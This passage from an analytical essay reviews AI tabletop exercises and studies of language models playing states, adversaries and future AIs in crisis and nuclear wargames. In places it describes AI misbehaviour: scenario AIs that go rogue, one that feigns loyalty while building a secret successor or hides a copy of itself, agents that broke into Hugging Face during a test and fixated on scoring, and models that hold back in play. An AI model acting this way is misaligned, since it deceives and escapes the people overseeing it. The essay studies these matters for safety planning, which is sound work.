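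How much this matters depends on how strongly the errors in different exercises are correlated. If *n* exercises have errors of similar size, and the correlation between any two is *r*, their average is only as reliable as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent exercises. With four exercises and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 1.6. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but agreement among four designs could easily be worth less than two independent results.

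Two Moonshots suggests that some findings depend heavily on who takes part. Participants who worried more about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or slow down China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with Beijing. A group of people who attend AI safety events will therefore tend to favour cooperation, whether or not someone is playing the AI. The choice of participants probably matters less for this question in Robot Insurgency, since everyone learned in the second turn that the AI was rogue.

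The objection has less force against the practical gaps that officials found, because these can be checked without taking a view on superintelligence. When the Robot Insurgency groups wanted to know which infrastructure to protect, they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors because they had nothing more detailed. An auditor could ask the agencies whether a better list exists, and could also check whether there is an agreed threshold for declaring an AI crisis or a working line to Beijing.

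More sessions with the same sort of people won't settle the remaining questions. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten RAND exercises about an AI-generated virus, with 119 participants in total. That is many more than Robot Insurgency had, but they were again officials, analysts and subject experts, in a scenario from the same organisation. Organisers could learn more by running Two Moonshots with officials who think the danger from AI is exaggerated. These officials would probably disagree with the earlier groups about China. If they too found that they had no way to check the company's claim, the usual participants' shared worries could no longer explain that result.

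## Do language models play the part better than people?

Organisers could give the AI's role to a model player (a language model that takes part in a game) instead of a person. A model can write a long plan in a minute or two, and it has no social reason to avoid boring the other players or betraying them. But most studies of model players have cast them as governments and military advisers, so they mainly show how well a model imitates people.

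### The same crisis for experts and models

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed comparison with human players. In the study, 214 people with military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds played a crisis game in 48 teams, and then OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game.

Each team advised the US president during a standoff near the Taiwan Strait between an American carrier group and many small Chinese militia vessels. The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American lives, protect the ships and avoid escalation. The teams recommended a response and rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. They then learned that the president had used the weapon regardless of their advice, and that it had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The researchers randomly varied the weapon's accuracy, the crew's training and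 China's reaction.

Each model by itself wrote the whole conversation of an imaginary six-person team, then gave the team's decisions. The imaginary members had backgrounds like those of the real players. The models and the people never played against each other. Each model played 80 games in the final comparison.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did. The number was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the newer models resembled the experts less. These counts may overstate the similarity, because "about as often" means that the researchers found no statistically significant difference, and 48 human teams are too few to reveal small differences.

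All three models were more likely than people to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the new weapon pick targets. GPT-3.5 was the most likely of the three to fire at Chinese vessels, and it did so more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, even though one priority was to avoid escalation.

The simulated experts made short statements and rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Instructions to argue more didn't help. Describing everyone on a team as a strict pacifist, or everyone as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to what the teams chose. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a model to play an AI with assigned goals, because the model may also play a friendly AI and a misaligned one the same way.

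The trouble may have come partly from making one model speak for six people. In-Q-Tel, a firm that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, built a system called Snow Globe in which language models can play characters, advise players, invent events and adjudicate. In *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System*, Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues (2025) describe a game that In-Q-Tel ran with the CIA in April 2025, where GPT-4o gave advice in one of six personas, including a Pacifist and an Aggressor. They found that the personas responded in distinctive ways. This is an informal observation by people who built and used the system, but it is relevant because GPT-4o was one of the models that failed the pacifist test. An organiser should probably give each character its own copy of the model, and check before the game that changing the character changes the play.

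### Newer models in nuclear crises

The models that Lamparth and colleagues tested are several generations old. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models, with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash playing the leaders of rival nuclear-armed states. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Random accidents sometimes replaced the chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had the accident knew about it.

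At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice because an accident pushed GPT-5.2 beyond the already extreme action it had chosen.

Some scenarios had a deadline and others had none. The table shows each model's record against the other two.

| Model | Without a deadline | With a deadline |
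|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 wins, 0 losses | 2 wins, 4 losses |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 wins, 4 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 win, 3 losses | 3 wins, 5 losses |

GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every game when there was no deadline, but it used nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline and won most of them. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change, as Payne acknowledges. The result is still a concern for anyone planning to put a model in a tabletop exercise, because a model that knows which round is the last may attack just before it ends, when an AI in the real situation would have no reason to. Organisers could avoid telling the model how many rounds there will be.

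Models can also make the mistake of mirror-imaging. Claude often acted more aggressively than it had announced, apparently on purpose. GPT-5.2, which valued consistency, attributed this to "poor self-calibration". Payne calls this projection, because GPT-5.2 didn't consider that an opponent might choose to break its word. A model playing the AI in place of a person could therefore make the same error.

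Models appeared less aggressive in a much larger study. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight American and Chinese models, using many variations of 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. In half of the scenarios, the models chose how far a state should escalate in a crisis. They chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of these answers, but to threaten nuclear force in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

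GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the gap between 95% and 2% can't simply be a matter of different models. Much of it comes from what the researchers counted. Payne counted games, and the average game had about 16 turns with two players, or roughly 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%

The chance per decision would have to be about 9% to reach 95%. The remaining difference probably reflects the accidents, the deadlines and an opponent that kept escalating. A reader who saw only one of these headline figures could easily conclude that models are reckless or very careful, depending on which one they saw.

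Neither study had people play the same scenarios, so neither can show whether the models were more warlike than human players would have been.

### A council that missed less

The National Security Institute at George Mason University has put models into live exercises with people. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a December 2023 game adapted from a Stanford scenario about Taiwan. Nine people, many of them former officials, formed a council of deputies that advised the president. GPT-4, without any special training, played a second council with the same nine posts. Institute staff played China and responded to each council separately over three turns.

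GPT-4 produced long, orderly lists of recommendations at each turn. The lists included plans for evacuation and humanitarian aid, a public communications strategy and a campaign against Chinese propaganda, none of which the human council had considered. After the game, the human players said they would probably have considered these ideas, and often adopted them, if an aide or an AI assistant had suggested them.

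These suggestions are useful, but people could have come up with them. Any experienced official has heard of evacuation plans. The people in the room had about 30 minutes to deliberate each turn and concentrated on what seemed most urgent. Lack of time and attention is one reason people playing an AI miss moves, and the model made up for it. But the game provides no evidence that the model could find moves no person would think of.

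The human council also used knowledge that the model didn't apply. Its members remembered that the US Navy had escorted tankers during the Iran–Iraq war in the 1980s, and proposed doing the same in the Taiwan Strait. They judged two groups of small islands near the Chinese coast indefensible, while GPT-4 recommended preparing for a rapid response there.

GPT-4 was unreliable as well. When asked at the start to rank the goals of all nine deputies, it did so for only four, and it skipped other questions. The staff didn't ask again because they wanted to keep the game realistic. This makes the model look worse than it might in ordinary use, where a user would repeat the question.

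China backed down against the human council but seized the islands when it faced GPT-4, whose early caution had convinced the Chinese side that the United States wouldn't fight. This difference comes from only one game. The people playing China were Americans who weren't fully separated from the human council and heard some of its discussions. Jaffer and Jones suggest that mirror-imaging may also have affected China's decisions.

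### A model as Russia

The institute's second exercise, in November 2025, is closer to the AI player's job because the model played the adversary. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a crisis in which Russia anchors a drilling platform, escorted by warships, in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. Fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries had to agree on a response each turn. An off-the-shelf version of ChatGPT decided what Russia did. The report calls it ChatGPT 4.0, which was an old model by then.

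The organisers gave the model a prompt that assigned weights to Russian institutions and priorities. The prompt also set a penalty for escalation, based on the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. The facilitator checked the model's moves for obvious errors but didn't rewrite them.

The model kept up a consistent campaign over five turns. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard ships to block the way, complained to the UN Security Council, stopped Arctic oil exports, released staged footage of the boarding and began underwater operations that Russia could deny. Together, these moves split the NATO players between those who wanted to keep up the pressure and those who feared losing the public argument. Some players also said the speed of the model's responses put them under constant pressure.

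Four outside specialists on Russia then assessed the model's play, along with the attachés. They recognised its tendency towards ambiguity and deniable pressure but found it too calm and methodical. It never made a nuclear threat, never tried to intimidate another leader personally and never overreacted to an insult. The Russia it portrayed also had no corruption, communication breakdowns or supply problems. Wolfe attributes much of this to the prompt, which rewarded caution and described Russia's institutions but not its leader's personality.

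The model got some details wrong. It justified a "Scientific Safety Zone" with a maritime treaty that doesn't provide for such zones, as the Latvian attaché pointed out during play. It also offered Poland better terms on Russian liquefied gas, which Poland doesn't buy. Specialists in the room can catch errors like these. But in a game about superintelligence, a model might claim that the AI has found a flaw in a power grid's software, and probably nobody at the table could tell whether such a flaw was plausible.

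The exercise had no human team playing Russia for comparison, so it can't show whether the model did better or worse than a person would have. It does show that a fairly old model can play an adversary for a whole game and force experienced people to make difficult choices.

### Many runs of one player

The clearest advantage of model players is that organisers can run the same situation many times, because a fresh copy of a model starts without the memory of earlier games that a person would have. This makes it practical to run the roughly 90 games of each version that a proper experiment may need, as long as models play the other roles too, because each game still takes an afternoon if people play the governments.

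Repeated runs also show how much a single game depends on chance. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, shuffling the order of the options. For questions about escalation, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. In 24% of cases, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. When a model plays the AI only once, its strategy may therefore be an accident of sampling.

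But more runs don't remove a bias that all the runs share. If the errors of any two runs have a correlation of 0.5, even a million runs give no more information than two independent players, by the earlier formula for correlated errors. Using models from several developers would help somewhat, although the models have all learned from much of the same writing.

The wording of the task can matter as much as the model. In the escalation scenarios, the average share of nuclear threats and nuclear use was 31% when the models advised North Korea and about 10% when they advised the United States. Some of this may be realistic, since states have different nuclear policies. Adding sentences that stressed the threat to the state's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike raised DeepSeek's share by eight percentage points but hardly changed Llama's. Lamparth and colleagues found that even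 the length of the simulated discussion affected how aggressive the decisions were. Whoever writes the prompt can therefore influence the AI somewhat as a facilitator does by setting the odds. Organisers should at least publish the prompt and try a few versions of it.

A fixed list of options limits a model as it would limit a person. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, and each time proposed to cooperate if certain conditions were met. The nuclear studies are near the fixed end of the spectrum that Matlin and colleagues use in their review, and AI tabletop exercises are near the open end, so the studies' findings may not apply to the exercises.

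Models sometimes refuse to play. *Crisis-Bench* (2026), which tests models on managing simulated public-relations crises for companies, reports systematic refusals. In the nuclear study, by contrast, the model with the most invalid answers refused only five times in more than 47,000 attempts. Organisers can't assume that a model willing to discuss a nuclear strike will also plan an AI's escape from its developers, so they need to test the actual role in advance. A model may also agree to play and then hold back, which is harder to notice than a refusal.

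### A model cast as a future AI

In nearly all of these studies, the model played a state, its leaders or their advisers, and in none did it play a future AI. People have written a great deal about how states and their leaders behave, and experts can compare the model's performance with the behaviour of real ones. The specialists in the Arctic exercise could object that the Kremlin is more volatile than the model's version of it, but nobody can correct a portrayal of a superintelligence in this way.

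Today's language models are weaker than the superintelligence in the scenario, so the argument that a weaker player can't predict a stronger one's moves applies to them as well as to people, even though they are AIs themselves. A model has probably also read many of the same novels, essays and forecasts about dangerous AI as the people at the table, perhaps including *AI 2027* itself, and may base the character on them. If it plays a misaligned AI that pretends to be loyal while it builds a secret successor, the organisers can't tell whether it worked out this plan or remembered it.

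The way developers train a model to behave can also affect how it plays the part, much as social habits affect a human player. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from training in which people rated its answers, though outsiders can't confirm this. A model trained this way might play a ruthless AI too gently until something in the scenario overrides its restraint.

Organisers also need to distinguish a model's performance from its own behaviour. A model asked to play a misaligned superintelligence does what it expects such a character to do, which doesn't show what the model would do if it had real access to computers and believed that nobody was watching. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test, not playing a villain, and became preoccupied with how the test was scored. A model asked to play an escaped AI in a tabletop exercise would more likely have talked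 about freedom or power, because most stories about escaped AIs are about those things.

In early rounds, when the AI in the scenario is only somewhat more capable than current systems, organisers might learn more by not giving a model a character to play. They could instead give it a task, tools inside the simulated world and a reason to cheat, and have the facilitator report what it does. This would have a firmer basis than a performance, although it would be evidence about that particular model under artificial conditions and would become less relevant each round as the imagined AI became more capable.

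Models can also carry out some moves that a person playing the AI can only announce. If the AI wants to persuade the President, the model can write the messages, and the person playing the President can decide whether they work. AI has already outperformed skilled human persuaders in text conversations, so a model could be more persuasive in this role than a human player. The President's player would still know that it was a game and might give in out of curiosity, as at least one volunteer in the AI-box experiment may have done. But the facilitator would no longer have to guess how persuasive the AI is.

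### A person with model assistants

Organisers could also have a person play the AI with help from several models. The models would suggest plans, look for flaws in them and draft messages, while the person kept track of the AI's goals and responded to the other participants.

The closest evidence comes from the Snow Globe game in April 2025. Six people used GPT-4o assistants to work out a response to a geopolitical crisis, but none of them is described as playing an AI. They rated the experience an average of 4.25 out of 5, and three-quarters reported that their assistant had suggested a course of action they hadn't thought of. Since three-quarters of six isn't a whole number, presumably not everyone answered, and the result may rest on three people out of four. The players also judged the benefits themselves, and nobody compared their plans with those of people without an assistant.

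The result does agree with what the human council in the Taiwan game said about GPT-4's suggestions. Both suggest that assistants can help hurried players miss fewer fairly obvious moves. A player with an assistant would probably have been more likely to think of having Agent-4 hide a copy of itself before the committee acted, since a reader of *AI 2027* thought of it without any special knowledge.

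The player's reading speed is a tighter limit. Some of the Snow Globe assistants' answers were more than 1,000 words long, and long answers seemed to put players off. At 250 words a minute, reading five 1,000-word answers would take 20 minutes of a half-hour round. Players should ask for a list of one-line options first and request details only for the two or three they might use. They could also have the models study the scenario for days before the game, when nobody is waiting.

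The person playing the AI still chooses among the assistants' suggestions, and may reject a good plan because it looks strange. In Kasparov's game against the World, the voters turned down a move that would have saved the draw, and someone playing an AI could make the same kind of mistake. The software can save every suggestion, which makes these choices easier to study afterwards. If the AI never resisted its developers, organisers could see whether nobody raised the idea or the player decided against it. This was unclear in the AI Futures Project's games.

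A separate model could also play each of the AI's factions. Each model would be given only its own faction's information, so a human player would no longer have to ignore one side's plans while playing the other. The models would have to send each other messages, which the safety team's player could try to intercept. The facilitator would have to limit the number of messages and moves, or the rulings would take too long.

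If only the AI player gets assistants, the AI has a built-in advantage. That may be right for a superintelligence, but governments in the scenario have AI systems too, and some players of the AI Futures game expect every important leader to rely on AI advice. If the President's player also gets an assistant, organisers have to decide whether the AI player can secretly influence its advice. The President would then have to decide how far to trust advice that is usually good, which could be one of the more realistic parts of the game.

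Organisers could test whether assistants help without running whole games. They could take one moment from an earlier exercise, give 40 people the same goals for the AI, and let a randomly chosen half use a model for 30 minutes. Security specialists who don't know who had help could then judge which plans would work. If the assisted plans were clearly better, that would show that assistants improve human play. It wouldn't show how close those plans come to a superintelligence's, because the specialists can only recognise a good plan if people are able to evaluate it.
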